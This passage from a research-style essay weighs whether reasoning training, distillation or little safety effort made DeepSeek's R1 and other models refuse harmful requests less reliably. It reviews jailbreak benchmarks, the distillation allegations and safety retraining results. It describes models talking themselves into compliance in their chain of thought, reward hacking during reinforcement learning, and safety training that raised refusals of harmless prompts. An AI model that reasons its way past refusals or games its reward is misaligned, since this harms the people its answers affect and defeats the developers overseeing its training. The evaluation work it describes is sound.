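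It is harder to show that reinforcement learning weakens refusals, and this matters more for the usual account of R1. Across five sets of harmful prompts, Cho and colleagues found that supervised reasoning training raised the rate of harmful answers by 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by three. They conclude that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards preserves safety.

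Large improvements in two of the six reinforcement-trained models outweigh the other results in that average. Both began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails prompts before any further training. Their rates fell to 52.6% and 38.0%. None of the other four models improved on BeaverTails, and the 32B model, which had the most reliable refusals to begin with, got worse by almost six points. So reinforcement learning seems to have slightly weakened refusals in the models that started with more reliable ones, though far less than supervised training did.

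Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt $x$ along several paths $r$, such as refusing or complying. Reinforcement learning usually adds a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model. If $g(r)$ is the chance that a path earns the reward, the best possible outcome of training gives each path the probability

$$p^\star(r\mid x)=\frac{e^{g(r)/\beta}\;p_{\text{ref}}(r\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

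where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference model and $Z$ makes the total equal 1. Take a model that refuses a harmful request 80% of the time and complies 20% of the time. Mathematics training pays nothing for either response to that request, so both probabilities stay the same. If training did reward compliance, with $\beta=0.5$, compliance would get a weight of $e^2\approx7.4$ and its probability would become

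$$\frac{0.2\times7.4}{0.2\times7.4+0.8}\approx0.65$$

The argument shows that a reward for mathematics does not directly train a model to stop refusing. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same parameters for all of them. Training on one kind of prompt can therefore change responses to another, as the overwriting hypothesis proposes. The penalty also constrained R1 only weakly. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so R1 could change a lot from its starting point.

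Yong and Bach's results on reinforcement learning conflict with Cho's. They found that their starting models complied with under 5% of harmful requests, while the reasoning models built from them complied with 60–95%. Two of those reasoning model families, UniReason and Nvidia's Nemotron, were trained to reason with reinforcement learning alone. However, Yong and Bach set a low threshold, counting an answer as a successful attack if it scored 2 or more on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5. Their models and prompts also differed from Cho's, so neither result refutes the other.

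*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between the two. It compared reasoning models with the assistants they came from and found that the average toxicity score of their outputs rose from 17.7% to 31.4% with reinforcement learning and to 41.9% with supervised training. The supervised models also refused 82.7% of harmless moral questions, up from 0.5%. Supervised training therefore seems to have made these models worse at deciding when to refuse, rather than simply more compliant.

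R1 had both kinds of training. Its supervised stage used about 600,000 worked solutions, far more than s1.1's, which would matter if supervised training is the harmful kind. But that stage also included general examples, which none of these before-and-after experiments reproduced.

### Two branches from one base

OLMo 3, an open model family with a published training recipe, is a closer parallel to V3 and R1. Its developers trained the same base model into both an ordinary assistant, Instruct, and a reasoning model, Think. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful requests, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

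| Model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Base plus reinforcement learning on mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |

Think gave more unsafe answers than Instruct on both sets, as R1 did compared with V3 in *Thoughtology*. The difference was already there after supervised fine-tuning (8.9% against 3.0% on SORRY-Bench), before reinforcement learning began on either branch. Latif and colleagues warn that the two branches had different data and objectives, so this comparison has the same flaw as the one between V3 and R1. Still, both branches refused far more reliably than the base model. In the last row, which is the nearest match to R1-Zero, reinforcement learning on mathematics changed the rate little, lowering it slightly on one set and raising it slightly on the other.

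Qwen3, like DeepSeek's V3.1, can answer with or without reasoning using the same parameters, which allows a cleaner test of the chain of thought itself. Latif and colleagues found that switching reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four model sizes they tested, by between 1.7 and 9.1 points, though the rise for the largest model could be due to chance. Yan and colleagues ran the same comparison with other prompts and a different judge, and found rises of 6 to 15 points.

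| Qwen3 model | Tester | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Latif and colleagues | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | Latif and colleagues | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | Latif and colleagues | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 4B | Yan and colleagues | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| 8B | Latif and colleagues | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| 8B | Yan and colleagues | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| 32B | Yan and colleagues | 7.6% | 23.1% |

Nothing else changed, so the written reasoning must have caused these rises. That supports the self-jailbreaking account, which depends on the excuse appearing in the chain of thought. As with V3.1, though, the comparison cannot show what reasoning training did to the parameters. The effect is also small compared with the 50-point gap between R1 and V3 in DeepSeek's jailbreak test.

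### Reasoning models that refuse

Some reasoning models refuse well. OpenAI's o1-preview came first in Cisco's test, and V4 Pro refused FAR.AI's direct requests. OpenAI also uses reasoning to strengthen refusals through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to think through written safety rules in its chain of thought before it answers. Without that training, a model might instead use its chain of thought to justify complying. Latif and colleagues cite deliberative alignment as a case where safety improved because developers trained for it directly.

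Experiments on open models suggest that a small amount of this training can have a large effect. Yong and Bach repeated the training of s1.1-7B with 50 added examples of reasoning about harmful requests, based on AI companies' usage policies. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept the original's scores in mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained the kind of excuse the original model had made, but the new model no longer acted on it. The safety training made the model less ready to comply but did not remove the faulty reasoning.

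Safety training can also come after reasoning training. VibeThinker-3B is a small reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. Latif and colleagues found harmful content in 15.4% of its responses, compared with 10.5% for the original model. They then trained it on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, which lowered the rate to 9.9%. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%.

Other attempts reduced reasoning accuracy more. Huang and colleagues trained s1.1-32B on 1,000 harmful questions paired with short, fixed refusals. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% scored by the model s1.1-32B was built from. Training on a second set of examples, with longer reasoning, preserved more accuracy (56.3%) but left harmful answers at 30.8%. They call this trade-off a "safety tax", and it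 would give any developer competing on benchmarks a reason to limit safety training.

Safety methods can also make a model less useful to ordinary users. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two such methods on a small R1-Distill model. Both eliminated failures on the paper's direct test, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.6% to 41.2% with one and 36.4% with the other. Both were also less reliable when the model had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. The extra refusals may be avoidable, since *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* found that such refusals almost disappeared when the safety training set grew from 500 examples to 3,000.

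Reasoning training therefore does not always leave a finished model with weaker refusals. A narrower claim is that it weakens them unless safety training accompanies or follows it. This fits s1.1 and LIMO well, but it fits R1 less well because DeepSeek did follow reasoning training with safety training. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the safety scoring model was trained on 106,000 labelled examples, and that the general reward training built on V3's pipeline and used a similar distribution of prompts. If R1 and V3 had similar safety data and R1's refusals were still weaker, reasoning training may have left R1 needing more safety training than V3 did. But R1 could also have had less safety training than V3, since only the end of its reinforcement learning used those rewards. In that case, the gap might have appeared even if reasoning training did no harm.

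DeepSeek saved three intermediate versions of R1 during training. It could measure their refusal rates to tell whether R1 lost refusals during the reasoning stages or never learned them well.

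## The case that distillation weakened refusals

People use "distillation" for two different claims about DeepSeek, and evidence for one does little to support the other. The first is that training small Qwen and Llama models on R1's data, to make the R1-Distill models, made them less safe. Nobody disputes that DeepSeek made these models, which it did openly and from its own data. The second is that DeepSeek trained its main models on answers from US models, copying their abilities without their safeguards.

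Both claims start from the fact that distillation passes on skills very well. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the smallest R1-Distill model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone solved 47.0%, while the R1-Distill model of the same size solved 72.6%. These results leave open why refusals would not transfer along with mathematical skill.

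### The R1-Distill models and their supposed parents

The broadest test of the small models comes from China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested all six on CHiSafetyBench, a two-part Chinese-language benchmark. In the first part, the model answers multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content. In the second, it answers risky questions about discrimination and "violation of values", a category that includes promoting terrorism and spreading violence or pornography. The scores for the second part are the share of questions the model refuses, the share it handles responsibly by offering positive guidance, and the share that get a harmful reply.

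Zhang and colleagues compared each R1-Distill model with a "base model" and concluded that distillation had damaged safety. On average, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 76.2% to 74.0%, refusals from 60.7% to 59.4%, and responsible replies from 55.6% to 50.7%. But harmful replies also fell, from 5.6% to 3.1%, which is odd if the models had become less safe.

The bigger problem is the choice of "before" models. Zhang and colleagues used the finished assistant, which Alibaba and Meta label "Instruct", in all six cases. DeepSeek's list of starting models shows that only one of the six distilled models started from an Instruct model.

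| R1-Distill model | DeepSeek started from | Zhang and colleagues' "before" model | Harmful replies, "before" | Harmful replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0% | 1.3% |
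| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0% | 0.9% |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 6.9% | 3.5% |

In the first five rows the two models are siblings. Alibaba turned Qwen2.5-14B into an assistant, and DeepSeek separately turned the same Qwen2.5-14B into a reasoning model. Zhang and colleagues describe the 14B and 32B models as going from harmless replies to some harmful ones, but the R1-Distill versions had never been those harmless assistants. A model that nobody has taught to refuse has few refusals to lose. (The numbers are also small. The percentages imply 463 questions, so 1.3% is six replies.)

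The choice of comparison model can reverse the conclusion. On one of Latif and colleagues' two sets of harmful requests, the OLMo 3 reasoning model gave nearly twice as many unsafe answers as the OLMo 3 assistant model, but about four fifths fewer than the base model it was actually built from.

To test whether distillation weakened refusals, a tester could compare each of the five R1-Distill models with its starting model, because all five starting models are public. The tester would need to format the prompts carefully, since a base model may continue a question instead of answering it, and the unsafe rate would depend on the format.

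The results hint at what such a test would find. The five models refused 59% to 63% of the risky questions, almost the same as the assistant versions of the same base models, which refused 59% to 64%. The five must have learned to refuse either from their original pre-training text or from the examples DeepSeek gave them. If they learned it from the examples, then distillation taught them to refuse.

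Wu et al. and Arrieta et al. compared the R1-Distill models with OpenAI's models rather than with the ones DeepSeek had started from, so their results also don't show what distillation changed.

### The one real before-and-after pair

That leaves R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made from an assistant model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Two groups compared it with that exact model and got conflicting results.

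In Zhang and colleagues' test, the model's replies became somewhat safer. It refused 55.1% of the risky questions, up from 52.5%, though that difference could be chance. Harmful replies halved, from 32 to 16 of the 463, which is probably not chance. The improvement came from the questions on violation of values, where refusals rose from 72% to 81%. On discrimination, refusals fell from 26% to 20%, though harmful replies hardly changed. The model also got worse at recognising risky content in the multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.6%.

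Zhou and colleagues found the opposite in English. The table gives the share of unsafe responses, and the last column gives the difference between R1 and V3 on the same tests.

| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Change in points | R1 minus V3, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies | 47.1% | 54.0% | +6.9 | −12.8 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 72.9% | 77.7% | +4.8 | +7.2 |
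| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 29.6% | 56.8% | +27.2 | +32.6 |
| Phishing over several messages | 96.0% | 100% | +4.0 | 0 |

The distilled model did worse on all four, although the difference on cyberattacks could be due to chance, since that test had only 377 prompts. The first row combines large changes in both directions. The model was more than 20 points less safe than Llama on subjects such as security risks, but 11 points safer on hate and toxicity.

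It had not simply stopped refusing. Given 250 harmless prompts, it refused 4.4% outright, while Llama refused 2.4%. Asked about Harry Potter's criminal history, it replied that it had no access to internal company information. But it was a slightly more skilful phisher, scoring 1.96 out of 5 for manipulating the victim against Llama's 1.61. (Llama 3.3 was also the judge of that test.)

Language and subject matter could both explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese text in pre-training, and that the Chinese examples in DeepSeek's data helped it understand the questions better. An English test would not show this gain. Zhang and colleagues' questions also cover offensive and extremist content, whereas Zhou and colleagues found the largest loss on a technical task, running harmful code. Most of the examples in DeepSeek's data were also technical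 tasks.

This pair also provides evidence about R1. Unlike the models in the earlier experiments on reasoning training, R1-Distill-Llama-70B learned from the full collection that DeepSeek used in R1's third training stage, including the general examples. It had no reinforcement learning, but its unsafe rate with the code tool still rose by 27 points, nearly as much as the 33-point gap between V3 and R1. Supervised examples alone can therefore produce a weakness of that size, and reinforcement learning need not be the cause of R1's.

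But comparing the pair can't separate the effect of distillation from that of reasoning training, because Llama learned to reason and learned from another model's answers at the same time. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would have to train one copy of Llama on R1's worked solutions and another on equally long solutions from a different source, such as people or Llama itself. If both copies lost the same number of refusals, the source of the examples wouldn't matter. Zhou and colleagues blame the fine-tuning, citing earlier work in which supervised fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training. For the small models, then, the effect attributed to distillation may be mostly an effect of supervised reasoning training.

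### What US companies and officials allege

The claim that DeepSeek distilled US models is mainly an accusation of misconduct, but it also includes an argument about safety. OpenAI began raising the claim privately soon after R1's release. Taipei Times (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on US laboratories. OpenAI also argued that safeguards are lost when another developer copies a model's capabilities.

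According to The News, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by using third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs from US models for distillation. This is evidence about how DeepSeek got access, but it does not show which DeepSeek model learned from the outputs or what they contained.

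Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) eleven days after the memo and included figures. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, out of 16 million attributed to three Chinese companies. It based this on network addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and said it had traced accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which would produce training data for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that it served as the scoring model in another model's reinforcement learning.

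Anthropic argues that US companies build systems to stop people using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". It gives no refusal rates for any distilled model.

In a White House memo of April 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols", ASIS International reports. This is a stronger charge than Anthropic's, which was that safeguards fail to carry over, not that people remove them on purpose. The same month Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack, citing DeepSeek's description of using "external data" to improve R1. This is thin evidence, because a developer can use outside material, such as the public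 exam questions and textbooks DeepSeek describes, without copying another model's answers.

The largest figure came in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. That is about 860,000 a day, more than all the examples in R1's supervised collection. Anthropic says DeepSeek was after Claude's reasoning, and that it also passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. It is unclear how many of the 12.1 million exchanges went into training. (If the account is right, anyone testing DeepSeek's service that month through certain coding tools may have been testing Claude.)

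Both companies compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on chips, so both have reasons to present the evidence as unfavorably to DeepSeek as possible. Even if every allegation is true, the July traffic came too late to affect R1 or V4 Pro. Anthropic gives no dates for the earlier 150,000 exchanges and does not name a model that DeepSeek trained on them.

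### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek has said little in public. The News reports that it did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. TechInformed reports that none of the three companies Anthropic accused in February had responded by the time it published its article.

DeepSeek's fullest answer is in its paper on R1, which was peer-reviewed at Nature. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek clarified technical details in response to reviewers' comments, including the kinds of training data it had used. In the paper's supplement, DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It concedes that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs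 in the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training.

This answer covers pre-training. For the later stages, *DeepSeek-R1* describes worked solutions written by DeepSeek's own models and checked by software, by V3 or by people. It does not say where the general examples that R1 took over from V3 came from, so it doesn't fully rule out that some were written by US models.

How R1 was trained gives some independent reason to doubt that its reasoning came from OpenAI. R1-Zero became good at AIME problems through reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to copy. OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought of o1, the obvious model to copy at the time. But DeepSeek says that V3-Base's training data included plenty of written reasoning from the web, some of which may have come from US models.

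### Whether refusals survive distillation

The safety argument has a gap in it, whatever DeepSeek did. In the usual form of distillation, a developer collects $N$ prompts $x_i$ with the teacher's answers $y_i$, and adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make those answers more probable. Training minimises the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The training loss counts every collected answer, whether it is a proof or a refusal. The student learns to refuse harmful requests if the collection includes examples of the teacher refusing them. Without such examples, nothing in the loss rewards refusing, and any tendency to refuse that the student already has may weaken as its parameters change.

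Suppose a developer sends a teacher model 10,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful, and the teacher refuses 180 of the harmful ones. A student model trained on all the responses gets 180 examples of refusals and 20 of harmful answers. If the developer instead keeps only the responses that solve the problem in the prompt, this removes all 180 refusals but may leave some of the 20 harmful answers. The student then has no examples of refusals to learn from, even though the teacher refused most of the harmful prompts.

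Losing 180 refusals could matter a great deal, since 50 safety examples were enough to make Yong and Bach's reasoning model refuse reliably. But distillation doesn't always remove refusals. DeepSeek distilled V4 Pro from its own specialist models, and V4 Pro still refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test. Those specialists may have been taught to refuse, whereas copying a US model's coding answers would not automatically teach a model to refuse.

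According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. If that is right, DeepSeek was using distillation to teach a model what not to discuss, and it could have collected Claude's refusals of requests about weapons in the same way.

Anthropic's argument is right about filters, because training on Claude's answers can't reproduce the separate software around Claude. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the refusals trained into the weights.

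In September, Anthropic said that its safeguards "do not transfer" to models that other laboratories distil from Claude. It also reported from its own research that a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. This is a good reason to expect skills to spread further than refusals, because better general reasoning helps with nearly any task, while a model has to learn which requests to refuse. None of the accusers has published a direct test, which would train two copies of a student on the same teacher's answers, one with the refusals left in and one with them taken out, and compare how often they refuse.

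Comparing companies also doesn't settle whether distillation weakened refusals. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of distilling Claude too, yet CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, including DeepSeek's. This would be evidence against the claim if GLM-5.2 had learned from Claude, but the traffic Anthropic measured dates from June and July 2026, which may have been too late to influence that model's training.

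### The gap between R1 and V3

Neither claim explains why full-size R1 was easier to misuse than V3 in DeepSeek's own jailbreak test. The R1-Distill models are separate models, so changes to them could not have affected R1. DeepSeek built both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, so any text from US models that reached V3-Base through the web affected both equally. Distillation from US models might help explain why both did worse than o1, but it can't explain a difference between V3 and R1 unless DeepSeek later gave them different data.

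It did give them different data, though how far they differed in refusals is unknown. R1's supervised collection consisted mostly of worked solutions, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, so a refusal had almost no way into that part. The refusals, if there were any, must have been among the 177,812 general examples. Those made up 22% of the collection, but they were short. Using DeepSeek's average lengths, their share of the text was

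$$\frac{177{,}812 \times 1{,}419.8}{804{,}745 \times 5{,}355.3} \approx 0.06$$

If every token had equal weight, as is common, at most 6% of the supervised training at that stage could have taught R1 to refuse. DeepSeek reused only "portions" of V3's supervised data there and does not say whether they included V3's refusals. If DeepSeek left out many of those refusals, R1 would have started its final round of reinforcement learning with weaker refusals than V3 had at the same point. That round included 12,000 prompts about harmlessness, 66,000 about helpfulness and about 80,000 reasoning problems.

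The R1-Distill models did not go through the round of reinforcement learning in which DeepSeek rewarded R1 for safe answers. The version of R1 that wrote the worked solutions they learned from had not been through it either. DeepSeek says it left out reinforcement learning to show how well distillation worked, and that it was leaving that stage to other researchers, which meant leaving them the safety training too.

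## The case that DeepSeek put little effort into safety

Reasoning training and distillation would each have weakened refusals as a side effect. DeepSeek may also have done little to teach its models to refuse, because it lacked the resources or had other priorities. If so, it could have closed much of the gap without changing how its models learned to reason.

### A critic and a defender

In February 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the ChinaTalk podcast that Anthropic routinely tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than practically any other model Anthropic had tested, and that nothing in it blocked such answers. Amodei did not think the model was dangerous yet, but he urged DeepSeek to take safety seriously.

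Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei had been arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, how many questions it had asked or how other models had scored. The claim that nothing blocked the answers is also hard to reconcile with *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, in which R1 gave harmful answers to just under half of the direct requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs. Anthropic's questions may have been more technical and so less obviously harmful. A test of a model's answers also cannot show how hard its developer tried to prevent harmful ones.

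Hartford, who defends DeepSeek, attributes the weakness to a small budget, saying that the company "spent less on safety training" and calling it "a resource issue". Hartford makes uncensored models and so has reason to see weak refusals as a minor fault. The essay gives no figure for what DeepSeek or any US company spent on safety. Cisco's DJ Sampath had guessed much the same in January 2025, but their agreement adds little because none of them cites evidence of DeepSeek's safety spending.

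DeepSeek has published one relevant budget. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the computing cost at $294,000, assuming each processor rents for $2 an hour. That includes $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for preparing the supervised data and $82,000 for training R1 itself. The total excludes V3-Base, salaries and earlier experiments on a smaller model.

DeepSeek used safety and helpfulness rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Even if that stage had used up the whole $82,000, and every step had cost the same, those 400 steps would have cost

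$$\$82{,}000 \times \frac{400}{1{,}700} \approx \$19{,}000$$

DeepSeek could therefore have doubled them for less than a tenth of what it spent on R1-Zero, so a shortage of money for computing doesn't convincingly explain R1's weak refusals. Staff and time may have been scarcer, since people have to write safety guidelines, check labels and attack the model before release, and R1 came out only 25 days after V3.

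### What DeepSeek has disclosed

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a paper on its training and capabilities but no safety report. It published one with the later, peer-reviewed version of the paper. That report uses benchmark results that DeepSeek recorded in April 2025, so DeepSeek must have finished it at least ten weeks after releasing the weights.

DeepSeek was late to report safety tests by the standard OpenAI had set for reasoning models. OpenAI published a system card, which is a report on a model's safety tests, with o1 in December 2024 and another with o3-mini eleven days after R1's release. Both gave results for harmful requests and jailbreaks. US companies have not always been so prompt, though. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, several weeks before it published a model card.

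The report was fairly candid when it did appear. DeepSeek reported that R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers to most jailbreaks, a finding it could easily have left out. It also warned in its ethics statement that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning would make such plans easier to carry out. Critics could see DeepSeek's advice that developers add their own filter as passing the problem to others, but Hartford recommends filters for every model, so the advice is weak evidence of neglect.

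Other parts of the paper are consistent with safety being a low priority. It gives 21 scores for each of five versions of R1, from R1-Zero to the final model, and none of the scores measures safety. With these scores, DeepSeek could show how each training stage affected mathematics, programming and Chinese general knowledge, but not how it affected refusals. The paper credits its core contributors with work on mathematics, code, data labelling and engineering, but credits none of them with work on safety. It lists many other contributors without describing their roles, and some of them may have worked on safety.

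DeepSeek disclosed less about safety for V4 than it eventually had for R1. The evaluations in *DeepSeek-V4* cover the model's knowledge, reasoning, programming, use of long documents and work as an agent. DeepSeek also had people compare V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks, and surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers about using V4 Pro for programming. The report's evaluation sections contain no safety test, and its discussion of limitations does not mention refusals or jailbreaks. V4's separate model card has no safety results either. For acceptable use, it refers API customers to DeepSeek's terms of service and people who download the weights to the MIT licence, which places no restrictions on harmful use.

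*DeepSeek-V3.2* lists three limitations of the model: narrower world knowledge than the best closed models, a need for longer answers to match their quality, and weaker performance on complex tasks. The list again omits jailbreaks.

By the time of V4, DeepSeek could train a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and organise blind human grading of office work, so it could surely have afforded to run and publish a safety benchmark. Hartford's budget argument is therefore weaker for V4 than for R1. But DeepSeek may have done safety work that it did not publish. V4 Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test, which would be very unlikely if DeepSeek had never trained it to refuse.

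The public jailbreak that worked on both V3.2 and V4 Pro is more informative about DeepSeek's effort than the missing results. As Struppek and colleagues point out, a developer cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore the last chance to find a weakness while it can still be fixed in every copy. Trying this jailbreak took Struppek and colleagues about 15 minutes. DeepSeek may never have tried it, may have known about it and released V4 Pro anyway, or may have attempted a fix that failed. Only the first two would be evidence of little effort.

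### R1's safety reward

R1's final training stage is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not ignore safety altogether. DeepSeek trained the model that scored R1's answers for safety on 106,000 prompts with model-written answers labelled "safe" or "unsafe". For the helpfulness scorer, it used 66,000 pairs of answers and had V3 judge each pair four times. DeepSeek had more labelled examples for safety than for helpfulness. It also published these figures, which OpenAI and Anthropic rarely do.

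The two scorers also learned in different ways, one from pairs of answers and the other from single ones. DeepSeek does not print the loss functions, but with $s$ for the score and $\sigma$ for a function that turns any number into a probability, the usual ones are

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma(s_{\text{better}} - s_{\text{worse}})$$

$$L_{\text{single}} = -y\log\sigma(s) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr)$$

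where $y$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Suppose two answers both explain how to make a poison. A scorer trained on pairs still has to prefer one of them, whereas a scorer trained on single answers can learn to give both a low score. DeepSeek chose the more suitable method for safety.

How much R1 learned from this scorer is another matter. DeepSeek prepared 12,000 safety prompts for reinforcement learning, but R1 probably saw only a fraction of them. In the first round of reinforcement learning, each step used 32 questions, and DeepSeek says it kept most settings for the second. If it kept this one, R1 saw 400 × 32 = 12,800 questions of all kinds while the safety reward was on. The full set had about 158,000 prompts, mostly on reasoning and helpfulness. If DeepSeek drew from it in proportion, the number of safety prompts was

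$$12{,}800 \times \frac{12{,}000}{158{,}000} \approx 970$$

If DeepSeek used only safety and helpfulness prompts in those steps, it would have trained R1 on about 2,000 safety prompts. DeepSeek does not give the mix, so the number could have been higher. Either way, DeepSeek never trained R1 on most of the safety prompts it had prepared.

DeepSeek kept this phase short to avoid reward hacking. In its example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while R1's score on competitive programming fell. The paper does not report the same problem with the safety reward, so DeepSeek could perhaps have dropped the helpfulness reward and continued with the safety one. It may have stopped both at 400 steps because it put programming ability ahead of stronger refusals, or only because it never tried separating the two.

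A thousand prompts could be enough. Yong and Bach restored refusals in a small reasoning model with 50 examples. But they used supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model exactly what to write. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce some safe answers itself before training can make them more common.

### How cheaply others restored refusals

If other groups could restore R1's refusals with little work and little loss of ability, DeepSeek could probably have done so too. Two Chinese groups tried to restore them in the full-size model.

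Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom fine-tuned R1 and all six R1-Distill models on about 50,000 examples, 6% of the number in R1's own supervised collection. Some examples taught the models to handle subjects such as discrimination and infringement of rights. The rest were worked reasoning problems, which the researchers included to preserve the models' reasoning ability. They updated every parameter and then tested the models on CHiSafetyBench, the Chinese benchmark they had used to study distillation.

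They report average scores for all seven models and for the six small ones, and R1's own scores follow by subtraction.

| CHiSafetyBench result | R1 | R1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Risky content recognised in multiple-choice questions | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Risky questions refused | 67.6% | 81.0% |
| Risky questions handled responsibly | 67.2% | 78.8% |
| Harmful replies | 0.6% | 0% |

(The paper's text says that refusals rose by 18.39 percentage points on average across the seven models. Its table shows a rise of 8.39.)

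The retraining did little harm to the models' reasoning. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, R1 lost 1.8 points, while one of the small models gained 5.0. Changes on a mathematics benchmark ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.1, and every model lost between 0.3 and 4.1 points on programming. These losses were much smaller than the "safety tax" Huang and colleagues found. Including reasoning examples in the safety data probably helped.

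But the experiment provides little evidence about the harms Western testers had measured. The original R1 gave harmful replies to only about three of the benchmark's 463 risky questions, so there was almost nothing to fix. In the multiple-choice part, R1 improved most at recognising incitement to separatism, where its accuracy rose by 72 points. None of the benchmark's five main areas is weapons or hacking. Zhang and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or check whether the retrained models also refused harmless questions.

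In September 2025, Huawei and Zhejiang University presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they had post-trained further and tested on disguised requests. Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules* that it blocked nearly 100% of threats across 14 common types and stayed within 1% of the original's capabilities. According to The AI Track's *Huawei and Zhejiang University Launch DeepSeek-R1-Safe at Huawei Connect 2025*, the training used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, about twice as many processors as DeepSeek used for R1, but the cost also depends on how long the training ran.

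The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring* reports that the model's near-perfect success rate dropped to 40% when testers disguised their requests with role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. Huawei gave an overall score of 83% and said this was 8 to 15% better than several other models, including the original R1. If Huawei meant percentage points, the original R1 scored between 68% and 75%, so the overall gain was modest.

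The overall score also depends on how many of the requests were disguised. If it is a simple average over plain and disguised requests, the share $w$ of plain ones satisfies

$$100w + 40(1-w) = 83 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w \approx 0.72$$

With equal numbers of each, the same model would have scored 70%. Huawei makes the chips and announced these results at its own conference, so it had reason to choose a flattering test. The harms tested also included politically sensitive content, which most Western safety tests leave out.

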